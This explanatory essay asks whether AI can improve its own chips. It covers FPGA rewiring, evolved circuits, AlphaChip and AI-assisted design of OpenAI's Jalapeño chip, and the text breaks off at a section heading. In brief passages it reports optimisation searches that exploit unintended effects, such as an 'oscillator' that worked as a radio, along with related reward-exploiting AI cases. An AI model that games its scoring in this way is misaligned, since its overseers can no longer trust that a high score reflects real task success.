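# Can software change its own chips? Hardware limits on recursive self-improvement

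## What would it take for software to improve its own hardware?

Recursive self-improvement is when AI does work that makes later AI better, including better at that same work. People may still take part in it. Most discussion of it concerns software improvements, in which an AI finds a better way to train AI systems, the resulting system finds a better way still, and so on. A rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability produced by this process would be an intelligence explosion.

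A program's substrate is the physical hardware it runs on. For the leading AI models of 2026, that is a set of data centres with many thousands of specialised chips. One question is whether a program can change the chips it runs on. Another is whether a cycle in which AI improves the hardware of later AI would keep accelerating, or whether some slow or finite part of the cycle would limit it.

### Programs, transistors and wiring

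A computer chip is a thin piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. Its basic part is the transistor, a device that switches between on and off, or 1 and 0, according to *AI Chips*, a primer from Georgetown University's CSET. Wires join a few transistors into a gate, which outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on its inputs. More wires join many gates into circuits that add, multiply or store numbers.

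A program is a string of those same ones and zeros, stored in memory. The chip reads the string in small groups of bits, and each group selects which of the existing circuits will act next and on which numbers. A running program therefore switches transistors on and off billions of times a second without moving any of them. Similarly, the holes in a player piano's paper roll determine which keys go down, and a new roll changes the tune without adding keys to the piano.

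A program is stored as bits, so a computer can overwrite it almost instantly, and a program can overwrite parts of itself. But the factory finishes a chip's transistors and wiring before any program runs on it. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the patterns on chips, and every layer has to line up with the others to within nanometres. The transistors are at the bottom, and above them are many levels of metal wires with insulation between them.

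Chips differ in how much flexibility they give software. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has circuits fixed at the factory for one kind of work. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* gives the example of Google's Tensor Processing Units, which do the array arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) handle a wider range of parallel arithmetic, but their circuits are just as permanent.

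An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a grid of small logic blocks with switchable connections between them. Loading a configuration file sets what each block computes and which blocks connect, so one chip can act as many different circuits. Microsoft is among the companies that use FPGAs, and Arizona State University's *The hardware revolution behind AI* (2026) describes the appeal of reconfiguring them as needs change instead of replacing them. However, the switches take up room and slow the signals, so an FPGA usually runs a given circuit more slowly than an ASIC would. An FPGA is the nearest thing to a chip that software can rewire, although the configuration file can only set switches that were built in at the factory.

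### How a new chip comes about

A new chip passes through roughly seven stages.

1. Specification. The designers decide what the chip must do, how fast, and within what limits of power, size and cost.
2. RTL. Engineers write register-transfer-level code, a text that describes how data moves between the chip's storage cells at each tick of its clock. They simulate the design, scan the code for errors and prove some parts of it correct.
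3. Layout. Design software turns the RTL into a list of gates, gives each gate a position on the silicon and routes the wires between them.
4. Tape-out. The designers send the finished layout to the chip factory, or fab. From the layout, specialised machines make the mask set, the patterned plates that work as stencils for the chip's layers. Changes after this point are slow and costly.
5. Fabrication. The fab coats a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a mask, and etches the pattern into the material underneath. It repeats this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps.
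6. Packaging. Usually at another plant, workers and machines cut the wafer into separate chips, test them and encase the good ones. AI chips commonly share a package with stacks of fast memory.
7. Deployment. Manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers, data centres install the servers, and programmers adapt their software to the new hardware.

The design stages of a chip (specification, RTL and layout) produce only files, which anyone with the right skills and software, including in principle an AI, can revise. From tape-out onwards, the work is physical, and different companies often do it. Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no fabs, while TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures chips that other companies design.

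### Good's argument, and the step from design to construction

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design still better machines, and then, he wrote, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. (Some quotations of the passage drop the proviso; the essay *Technological Singularity* keeps it.)

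The machine could out-design people almost by definition, but the definition doesn't guarantee an explosion. For one thing, better designs have to keep coming at a bearable cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) questions Good's word "unquestionably" on this ground, since an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if one part of the feedback loop gets stuck.

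The other gap, between designing a better machine and building it, matters more for hardware. A design can't compute anything until someone builds it. Good's wording keeps the two steps separate. His paper opens with the "early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, which is a job for people. He then says that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later machines, but his argument doesn't cover who will build them.

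His earlier writing has the same gap. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was constructed, and then asking it to "design a far more economical and larger machine". Because he worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example "by becoming larger". But a computer grows larger only when someone makes more hardware and connects it. The same chapter mentions robots, which the machines would design and whose "brains" would sit in the main machines, but Good discussed them as a cause of unemployment and did not suggest that they build computers.

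By "explosive" Good meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", so his claim is about speed. If each round of improvement has to wait for a factory, the round takes at least as long as that wait. A defender could answer that Good took construction for granted, since factories turn drawings into machines all the time. That is a fair answer to whether the better machine ever gets built, but not to how quickly.

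### Three feedback loops

Some designs take much more work to build than others. A new training algorithm needs a training run but no new factory, while a new chip needs masks, wafers and a place in a fab's schedule. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore splits Good's single cycle into three loops, which differ in what AI improves and how long the improvement takes to reach the next AI.

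| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen before the next AI benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Software loop | Algorithms, training data, and methods for getting more out of a trained model | A training run, about three months for a leading model; fine-tuning is quicker |
| Chip-technology loop | The quality of chips, through the research now done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Fabs adopt the new technology (months), then print a stock of new chips (many months) |
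| Chip-production loop | The quantity of chips, with AI and robots doing everything from mining to running the fab | Construction of new fabs (years) |

All three loops raise effective compute, which is the amount of physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The software loop raises efficiency and can run on a fixed stock of chips, while the two chip loops increase physical computation.

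The name "chip-technology loop" can mislead, because the AI's work in it would be research and design, which Forethought classes as virtual. The loop still depends on fabs, since a better design can't improve later AI until a fab has made the chips, but it doesn't require more fabs. Some parts of the loop are much slower than others. A fab can often start making a new Nvidia design without delay, whereas an advance in ASML's chip-printing machines has to wait until ASML has built the machines and fabs have installed them.

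Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first and chip production last. AI companies can generate their own data on software work and see their own workflows directly. Chip specialists often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, outside the AI companies, and testing a hardware idea takes a physical experiment.

### What counts as altering its own chips

Writers disagree about how much of this counts as recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues trace the phrase to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised it in the 2000s as an extension of Good's argument. They complain that people use it inconsistently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts any process in which AI helps advance its own research and development, and even its narrowest version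 includes better chip designs and manufacturing processes.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group at an October 2026 meeting that tried to list conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. The members soon found that they had to settle what they meant by the term, including whether it included an AI that does all the work except that people must "keep feeding it more hardware".

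The broad sense, in which people may still take part, is the useful one for asking about chips because it leaves how much the AI does as a question for evidence. It also clarifies the word "self". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea concerns feedback in the development of technology and doesn't require any single program to rewrite its own code. An AI that helps design its successor's chip is part of that process, even if it never runs on the chip itself.

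"Altering its own chips" can then mean three things, and an answer for one is no answer for the others.

A program might change the chip it is running on. On a GPU or an ASIC, it would have to rearrange finished metal and silicon. On an FPGA, it might load a new configuration. If this worked, it would avoid the need to manufacture a new chip.

A program might design a successor chip by working on its specification, RTL and layout. This leaves the chip in use unchanged. Machine learning already helps with modest design work. For example, Arora's research group at Arizona State University uses it to narrow the millions of possible ways to configure an FPGA, so that engineers find good designs faster.

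A program might also pay another company to make the successor chip, as Nvidia does with its own chips. An AI with money, a finished design and somebody willing to sign the contract could in principle do this. Like Nvidia, it would then depend on the fab's queue and staff. An AI that ran the fab itself would escape some of that dependence, but it would first have to take on a far larger job.

### Bentley's objection

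In October 2026, Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reported on a Chinese paper that sorts AI systems into five levels by their capacity for self-improvement. The article also described an experiment from earlier that year in which a system called A-Evolve-Training tried out training techniques on a 30-billion-parameter language model over four rounds and modestly improved the model's benchmark scores.

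Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called the idea that an AI will start generating better and better AIs by itself "nonsense", and noted that programs that refine their own performance have existed for decades. He thinks real recursive self-improvement requires a system that can enhance its own training and hardware, and test the result exhaustively in real-world settings.

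This claim can be read as a definition, under which a process that leaves the hardware unchanged does not count as recursive self-improvement. There is little to argue about on that reading, since the broad definition draws the line elsewhere. The claim is more interesting as a prediction that such a process will not improve much.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that better hardware mostly makes a system faster, and that only new algorithms make it better at improving itself. That distinction is now partly outdated. Companies train AI models with enormous amounts of computation, and more computation makes a model more capable as well as faster, so better hardware can also increase a system's capacity to improve itself.

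Conitzer ran a small trial that shows the dependence on computing resources. He used a single general prompt to ask a commercial AI to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. The AI did this without help and improved the result when asked, but the new model was far less capable than the AI that made it. This did not surprise Conitzer, because the available computing resources allowed only a small model. The trial offers Bentley only limited support, because an ordinary user's account can use a tiny share of the computing power that an AI company already owns. Conitzer thinks a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for an AI to train something more powerful than itself.

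Bentley's prediction would gain support if AI research turned out to need ever more computation for its experiments, so that progress faded once the stock of chips stopped growing. Evidence that past improvements in algorithms depended on the simultaneous growth in computing power would also support it. Sustained improvement on a fixed stock of chips would count against it.

Evidence that AI can design chips and get them made would leave his condition intact but undermine his use of the word "nonsense", because AI systems would then be meeting the hardware part of that condition. The demand for exhaustive testing in the real world would remain, and faster chips do little to shorten a test that has to wait for events outside the computer.

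## What can a program change about the chip it is running on?

Bentley's condition for real self-improvement includes hardware, and the hardware nearest to a program is the chip it runs on. A program can change the numbers stored in that chip, its speed and, on an FPGA, the circuits its logic blocks form. Software cannot add a transistor to a finished chip or move its wires.

### Memory, speed and firmware

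Memory is the easiest thing to change. A bit in a computer's main memory is an electric charge on a tiny capacitor, and a bit in the faster memory on the processor is a loop of transistors that hold one another on or off. Writing a new value moves only electrons, and a second write restores the old value. An AI model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are stored in this kind of memory. An AI that retrained itself or edited its own code would therefore be changing memory, and the software loop consists entirely of such changes.

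Most processors also let a program with enough privileges, such as the operating system, raise or lower the supply voltage and the frequency of the clock signal, which sets the pace of the circuits. The change takes effect in a fraction of a second and is easily reversed, but the possible speedup is limited. The power that a chip spends on switching grows with the frequency and with the square of the voltage, so running it 10% faster at a 5% higher voltage raises that power by about 21% (1.10 × 1.05² ≈ 1.21). Beyond some speed, signals fail to reach the end of their paths before the next clock tick, and the chip makes mistakes.

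Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip and manages its power and memory. Many processors also have microcode, a table that breaks complicated instructions into steps that the circuits can perform. Manufacturers patch both to fix bugs. A firmware update rewrites flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. A microcode patch usually goes into a small memory on the processor and is lost when the power goes off, so the computer reloads it at every start. Either kind of patch can change the order in which the chip uses its circuits, but not the circuits themselves. The chip normally checks that a patch carries the manufacturer's digital signature, so a program can't simply install its own.

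### Changes that nobody can undo

Many chips contain electronic fuses, thin links that the chip can break with a burst of current. Manufacturers use them to record a serial number, switch off a faulty section so they can sell the rest of the chip, or stop a device from returning to old firmware. Software can blow some of these fuses if the manufacturer allows it, but it can't repair them.

Ordinary use also wears a chip out. Heat and electric fields slowly change how readily the transistors switch, and current gradually moves metal atoms in the thinnest wires, which may eventually make a wire fail. The model of a chip's lifetime carbon emissions in *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (Sudarshan, Arora and Chhabria, 2026) includes an ageing factor for the extra energy an old chip uses to do the same work as a new one. Software can also cause hardware faults or speed up wear.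 All of these permanent changes disable or degrade parts of a chip, and none gives it a new circuit.

### How an FPGA rewires itself

An FPGA allows the deepest change that is still reversible. Most of its logic consists of lookup tables, which are very small memories that do the job of logic gates. Each table's inputs select which of its stored bits to read out. A table with two inputs holds four bits, one for each possible combination (00, 01, 10 and 11). If the bits are 0, 1, 1, 0, the table outputs 1 when its inputs differ. Changing the last bit to 1 turns it into a different gate, which outputs 1 when either or both inputs are 1. A table with six inputs holds 64 bits and can replace any circuit that has six inputs, one output and no memory of its own.

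Short wires run between the tables and meet at switches, which are transistors turned on or off by other stored bits. The bits for the tables and switches form the configuration memory, so rewiring an FPGA means writing to that memory, and writing the old file back undoes the change. Loading the configuration memory can take several milliseconds, according to Harding, Miller and Rietman in *Evolution in Materio*. The most common kind of FPGA loses its configuration without power and reloads it at every start.

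A design running on an FPGA can rewrite part of the chip's configuration itself. According to *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026), modern FPGAs accept a new configuration for one part of the chip while the rest keeps working. Some also have an internal port through which circuits on the chip can reach its configuration memory. On AMD's Xilinx FPGAs, this is the internal configuration access port. Engineers first divide the chip into a fixed region, which holds a small controller, and one or more regions that can change. To swap a circuit, the controller isolates the changing region from its neighbours, reads a new configuration file from memory and sends it through the port. It then resets the new circuit and reconnects it. The controller can't safely overwrite itself during the swap, and the design can't change the port, which is permanent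 circuitry.

In most such systems, engineers prepare the configuration files in advance, and the chip only swaps between them. *Real Time Evolvable Hardware for Optimal Reconfiguration of Cusp-Like Pulse Shapers* (Lanchares, Garnica and colleagues, 2024) describes an FPGA that searched for its own settings. The chip filtered pulses from a sensor that measures particle energy. Radiation damages these sensors, and the filter then gives wrong readings unless somebody retunes it. A processor built from the FPGA's own logic tried values for the filter's four parameters, kept those that brought the output closest to a reference signal, and combined and altered them at random to get the next batch. There were about a trillion possible combinations. In 150 runs from random starting points, the search always found the best one, in under four seconds on average.

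The chip was tuning its own circuit without human intervention. However, the four parameters are numbers that a fixed filter reads, 40 bits in all, and the search did not change the chip's wiring. The search's speed also depended heavily on the problem. An earlier version for a differently shaped filter, also with four parameters, took 22 minutes on average and more than three hours in the worst case.

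### Thompson's experiment

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, ran a search of this kind on the wiring itself. His experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) used a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 grid of cells on a test version of a Xilinx FPGA. Each cell could compute any function of two inputs and, in this experiment, connected only to its four neighbours. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so 1,800 bits described the whole corner. The connections inside this chip carried signals in one direction only, so no setting could damage it and the search could try any of them.

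The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. With a clock, it could easily have done this by counting ticks between one wave and the next, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves repeat, and many people thought 100 such cells could not tell the waves apart.

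A desktop computer ran the search with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits and loaded each one into the real chip. It then played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order and measured the average output voltage for each. A string scored higher the more its output differed between the tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the program made the other 49 by combining strings, favoring high scorers, and flipping two or three bits at random. Testing a string took five seconds, so a generation took about four minutes and all 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

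The scoring had to reward small improvements. In earlier attempts the score depended only on whether the output was above or below the line between 0 and 1, and those attempts failed.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best one put out a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output, and by generation 1,100 it held the output almost perfectly at 5 volts for the slow tone but still copied the fast one. Some waveforms would have looked absurd to a digital designer, because the cells were not behaving as on-off gates. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope except for a few stray spikes. These disappeared by about generation 4,100, and the last 1,000 or so generations made no visible difference.

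Thompson then worked out which cells mattered. Only about half of the circuit had any path of wires leading to the output. He also had a program hold cells at a constant value, one after another, and check whether the circuit still worked. He found that 32 cells were enough. But holding certain cells constant degraded the circuit badly even though they had no path to the output. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Later work on the circuit found that they lie along connections where tiny delays matter.

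The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly within about five degrees of 31°C, the range of the chip's case temperature during the search. When Thompson warmed it to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a well-known collection of such cases, makes the stronger claim that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, but Thompson measured a working range of about ten degrees.

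The circuit also depended on its particular patch of silicon. When Thompson loaded it into a different 10 × 10 area of the same chip, it lost about 7% of its score. Another string from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new area, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit worked less well on a second chip of the same model. Harding and colleagues describe an oscillator that another group had evolved on an FPGA, whose frequency also changed slightly on another chip.

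Thompson thought he could fix this by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. He expected this to push the search towards circuits that work anywhere, but warned that it might not work.

### The oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a stranger case. Layzell had built a board of programmable switches that could connect plug-in components in any combination, and he plugged in ten transistors. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Oscillators normally get their timing from a capacitor, but this one had to work without one. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so he also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise, to give the search somewhere to start.

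Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating properly. They seem to have worked as radios, amplifying radio waves from nearby computers that were steady enough over each two-millisecond test to score well. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. The score did not depend on whether a circuit produced its signal or received it.

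Even the real oscillators depended on their surroundings and on the particular parts used. Some stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulated version did not oscillate, even though it included the unintended capacitance that the researchers expected in the real circuit.

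### What a search on real hardware can find

In both experiments, the search used whatever raised the score, including effects that engineers work hard to keep out of their designs. This also happens with methods other than genetic algorithms, and it has continued since the 1990s. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 more cases of unexpected solutions, many from systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) and some from large language models.

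Thompson's result gives some support to the hope that AI could get much more out of existing chips. Digital designers treat a transistor as either on or off and ignore everything in between, because that makes large circuits possible to understand. Thompson's search was not restricted in this way, and it found a very compact circuit. He thought a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon for the same task, though he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong.

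But the rule lets the same design work on every copy of a chip, at any temperature within its rating. An AI company that spreads a model over thousands of chips badly needs that. A circuit that works only on one corner of one chip would require a new search for every other chip, and perhaps another as each chip aged.

The experiments are even weaker evidence about general computing. Thompson's circuit made one yes-or-no decision about a slow signal, whereas a processor has to run any program and produce the same result each time. The search also took weeks to set 1,800 bits, and a large modern FPGA has hundreds of millions. Thompson pointed out that tasks with faster signals allow much shorter tests, but nobody can test a whole processor the way he tested his circuit, by watching a single output. Neither system modified itself, because a separate computer ran the search and the search left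 that computer unchanged.

Rewiring an FPGA turns a design into a working circuit within milliseconds of loading the configuration. Other designs have to be built first. In a case Bentley contributed to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, his program evolved designs for tables, and somebody had to build the one that was then used for nearly two decades.

However, a finished chip has a finite number of settings. Thompson's corner had 2^1800, or roughly 10^542, which is far more than any search could try, but all of them used the same 100 cells. A feedback loop that only rewired an FPGA might improve it for a long time, because good settings are hard to find, but it could never do better than the best circuit the existing cells can form.

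### What rewritable logic costs

The area the switches take up also makes an FPGA a poor place to start such a loop. Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, estimated that the lookup tables and the storage cells beside them, which do the actual computing, take up 3.4% of the area of a typical logic block and the wiring around it. Most of the rest makes the connections programmable. An ASIC needs little more than the 3.4%, so the same logic should take at least 29 times as much silicon on an FPGA (100 / 3.4 ≈ 29).

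Their measurements were close to this. They implemented test circuits both on a commercial FPGA and as ASICs, using the same generation of chip technology. On average, the circuits that used only lookup tables took 35 times as much area on the FPGA, with a range from 17 to 54. These circuits were also 3.4 to 4.6 times slower, depending on whether the FPGA was the fastest or the slowest grade, and used 14 times as much power for switching.

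FPGA makers narrow the gap by building common circuits permanently into the chip, mainly multipliers and blocks of memory. Test circuits that used both took 18 times as much area as an ASIC instead of 35 times. Kuon and Rose estimated that a design that fully used every part of the FPGA could bring this down to about 4.7 times. The fixed blocks did little for speed.

Neural networks mostly multiply and add numbers, so they suit these fixed blocks. To match an ASIC's performance on neural networks, an FPGA needs 4 times the area and 3 times the power, according to ratios that Sudarshan and colleagues take from an earlier comparison. On the same basis, Kuon and Rose's figures for plain logic give a gap of at least 119 times the area (35 × 3.4). The two results show how much the gap depends on the job, but not how fast FPGAs have improved, because they come from different workloads and different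 generations of chip. For image processing the FPGA needs 7.4 times the area but only 1.25 times the power, and for cryptography the FPGA and ASIC are level.

The FPGA does better against less specialised chips. In a test with Llama 2, a language model from Meta, it matched an ordinary processor while using about 9% as much power.

### When rewiring pays

An ASIC can lose its advantage when the algorithm changes. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of a chip that uses 30% of its area for one mathematical function. If AI developers stop using that function, the area is wasted for the rest of the chip's life.

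Suppose a company changes its algorithm every two years and each algorithm needs its own circuits. An ASIC costs $10,000 to make and draws 500 watts, and each new ASIC design costs $100 million. Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so running one ASIC for two years costs about $700. At the ratios for neural networks, the FPGA equivalent costs $40,000 once, plus $2,100 in electricity for each algorithm. Apart from those ratios, the figures are illustrative, and they leave out cooling and the work of writing the FPGA designs.

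For N algorithms, the FPGA route costs $40,000 + $2,100 × N for each chip in use. The ASIC route costs N × ($10,000 + $700 + that chip's share of the design cost). Which route is cheaper depends mostly on how many chips the design cost is spread across.

| ASICs in use | Design cost per ASIC | ASIC cost per algorithm | The FPGA is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $110,700 | the first algorithm |
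| 10,000 | $10,000 | $20,700 | the third |
| 1,000,000 | $100 | $10,800 | the fifth |

For the fleet of a million, the FPGAs would not break even until their ninth year of service. In one comparison, Sudarshan and colleagues assume that an owner replaces an FPGA about every seven and a half years, which would delay the break-even point further. If the extra electricity an FPGA used for one algorithm ever cost more than a new ASIC and its share of the design, the FPGA would never break even.

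Sudarshan and colleagues made a similar comparison of carbon emissions from design, manufacture, operation and disposal, for a million systems and two years per application. FPGAs caused 164% more emissions than ASICs for a single neural-network application, but 46% less for five applications in a row. The two broke even at about three applications.

Rewiring also saves time, which matters more than money or carbon for the speed of a feedback loop. In the same model, writing, compiling and testing a new FPGA application is assumed to take roughly one to five and a half months, compared with one to three years for a chip design project. These assumptions are based on advice from industry, since companies seldom publish such figures. An AI that wrote the FPGA code itself might shorten the development time considerably.

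However, an AI company doesn't usually have to choose between FPGAs and a new ASIC for each algorithm, because a GPU can run a new algorithm as software. This makes the case for FPGAs much weaker. When Sudarshan and colleagues compared FPGAs and GPUs on neural networks that had to run fast, the FPGA needed five applications to beat a GPU that could serve only two of them, and 11 to beat a GPU that could serve five. When they put energy efficiency first, the FPGA never beat the GPU that could serve five, even after 32 applications. The FPGA won throughout on one narrow task, sorting data close to a particle detector at the Large Hadron Collider. For running AI models in large batches, *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* concludes that using an FPGA as a slower GPU is rarely worthwhile.

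## Can AI design the next chip it will run on?

Unlike a rewired FPGA, a successor chip can have any circuits a fab can print. AI systems already help design such chips, but how much they do varies a lot. At Google, an AI arranged circuit blocks that people had designed. At a startup called Architect Labs, two people wrote a specification and an AI produced everything after it.

Many chip companies already use AI in the less ambitious way, to look for better layouts for circuits that engineers have written. By 2024 Cadence and Synopsys, two of the main suppliers of chip-design software, had announced that such tools of theirs had helped complete hundreds of designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

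### AlphaChip and the placing of blocks

One part of a modern chip may contain hundreds of macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays. Their positions determine the length of the wires between them, which affects the chip's speed and power. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes an AI that learned to place macros as if it were playing a game. Starting with an empty grid, it places one macro at a time. A separate program then spreads the smaller cells around the macros, and the AI receives a score. The chip's true speed and power aren't known until design software has routed every wire, so the score is a stand-in that combines wire length with how crowded the cells and wires are.

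AlphaChip, Google's chip-layout system, works faster after training on earlier chip blocks. On an open-source processor, a version without that training took 48 hours to approach what a trained version produced in six, according to *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) by Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the work, and Dean. The paper lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, which taped out in August 2020, then 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, which taped out in October 2022. The Decoder reports that AlphaChip's wiring on the v5e was 3.2% shorter than that of Google's human experts. People designed the architecture and wrote the RTL, and the TPU team decided which layouts to accept. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win that team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating the experts on the metrics.

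Researchers dispute whether it beats older methods. In early 2023, a group of chip-layout researchers tested their own rebuilt version and questioned Google's performance claims. Goldie and colleagues replied that the group had left out the practice stage, used 26 processes to gather experience instead of Google's 512, stopped training too early, and tested on older manufacturing technologies. Another critic, Igor Markov, accused Google's researchers of cherry-picking and misreporting, which they deny. They also point out that *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated his concerns and upheld the work in 2024, and that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

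The first group then reran its tests to address Google's objections. The revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) uses the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, ten times as many processes as before, twice the recommended amount of training and newer technologies. It compares AlphaChip mainly with simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random moves and keeps the good ones. Early on, the method also accepts some bad moves so that it doesn't get stuck.

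The nine test cases were three circuits, each in three technologies. Annealing got the best score in six, although AlphaChip had trained on that score. Annealing also produced shorter wiring than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven. AlphaChip did better in six on a measure of how badly signals miss their deadlines. On the two larger circuits, human experts came out ahead in five of six cases. For one of those circuits, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours, counting a GPU as ten CPUs, while annealing used about 900 and a commercial tool from Cadence used fewer than three. Cheng and colleagues also found that, among layouts that scored well, the score was a poor predictor of whether signals would arrive on time in the final chip.

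On the one block Google has made public, their runs scored better than Google's own reference run, so they had probably set the system up properly. Their results are strong evidence against AlphaChip's superiority on public circuits. The results don't show how AlphaChip performed on TPU blocks, which outsiders don't have. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat two leading commercial tools in a blind internal study in 2020, by 13 to 4 and 15 to 1 with some ties, but the software licences forbid public comparisons.

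The dispute over AlphaChip matters less to the chip-technology loop than its intensity suggests, because nearly all the competing methods are programs. One of them placed every test circuit in under two hours. If AlphaChip's critics are right, other software does the job better. Either way, the gain is a few per cent less wiring on a chip whose purpose, architecture and logic came from people.

Goldie and Mirhoseini have since moved beyond that narrow task. In December 2025 they launched a company, Ricursive Intelligence (2025), with $35 million from investors, to automate every stage of chip design. Its business plan is essentially the chip-technology loop, but the launch announcement did not present a chip.

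### What AI did in Jalapeño

The strongest case of AI helping to design a real AI chip is Jalapeño, which OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled in June 2026. Jalapeño is built for inference, or running a trained model. OpenAI (2026) designed the architecture around its own current and planned models. Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

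OpenAI's engineers began using a model called o3-mini on the design in early 2025. It worked largely on arithmetic circuits, the units that multiply and add. These suit an AI because the correct answer is always known. A model can rewrite the RTL of a multiplier, and a tool can check whether the new version behaves exactly like the old one. If it does, other tools estimate its area, speed and power, and the model tries again. The models looked for different ways to build the same function, hardware that two functions could share, and better ways to divide a calculation between clock ticks. According to a later post by OpenAI, one redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one tick instead of two.

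At the Hot Chips industry conference in August 2026, OpenAI compared some circuit blocks designed with AI assistance with human baselines. Tom's Hardware reports improvements of 56% for a multiplier that handles BF16 (a 16-bit number format common in AI), 21% for a block that multiplies pairs of 4-bit numbers and adds the results, and 10% for a circuit that keeps a running total in 32 bits. It groups these under power, performance and area but doesn't specify which one each figure measures.

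Larger parts of the chip shrank by a smaller percentage. The matrix unit, which does most of the multiplication, shrank by 10% overall and the vector unit by 8%, though OpenAI's later post gives 13% for the vector unit. These units share the chip with memory, control logic and networking, so the percentage reduction for the whole chip must have been smaller still.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, at peak throughput on three open models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt of rated chip power as the Nvidia systems it was compared with. Staff of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, call the comparison somewhat unfair because those Nvidia systems are an older generation with older memory. Jalapeño still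 produced more text per megawatt than Nvidia's newer Rubin did in early results, though the two were about level per dollar. All the figures came from OpenAI, and the test used single requests of a fixed length, which are easier to tune for than the long exchanges that AI agents generate.

The AI's smaller circuits can explain only a little of that advantage. Suppose the matrix and vector units drew half of the chip's power and a 10% smaller circuit drew 10% less power. The AI's changes would then have saved about 5%, while the measured gain was 50% to 90%. Shan and colleagues attribute most of the gain to an architecture that moves data less, and OpenAI has not said that AI invented it.

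AI did more on the software side. A chip needs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a step of a language model's attention calculation, as fast as the circuits allow. Writing them for a new chip is slow, expert work. For selected blocks of one open model, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by OpenAI's experts. OpenAI notes that this speedup does not apply to the whole model. Within two months, its coding agent also helped the team get three models that were not in the original plan running well. This work shortens the last stage of a chip's development, and the gains don't require manufacturing a new chip.

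OpenAI has repeated the circuit work on other companies' chips. Its models found improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area on AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised. OpenAI equates this to about a year of normal progress in under five months. AMD included some of the changes in a design it has sent for manufacturing. This matters for the feedback loop because GPU makers sell to competing labs, so one lab's model can improve the hardware its competitors use.

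### Nine months or sixteen

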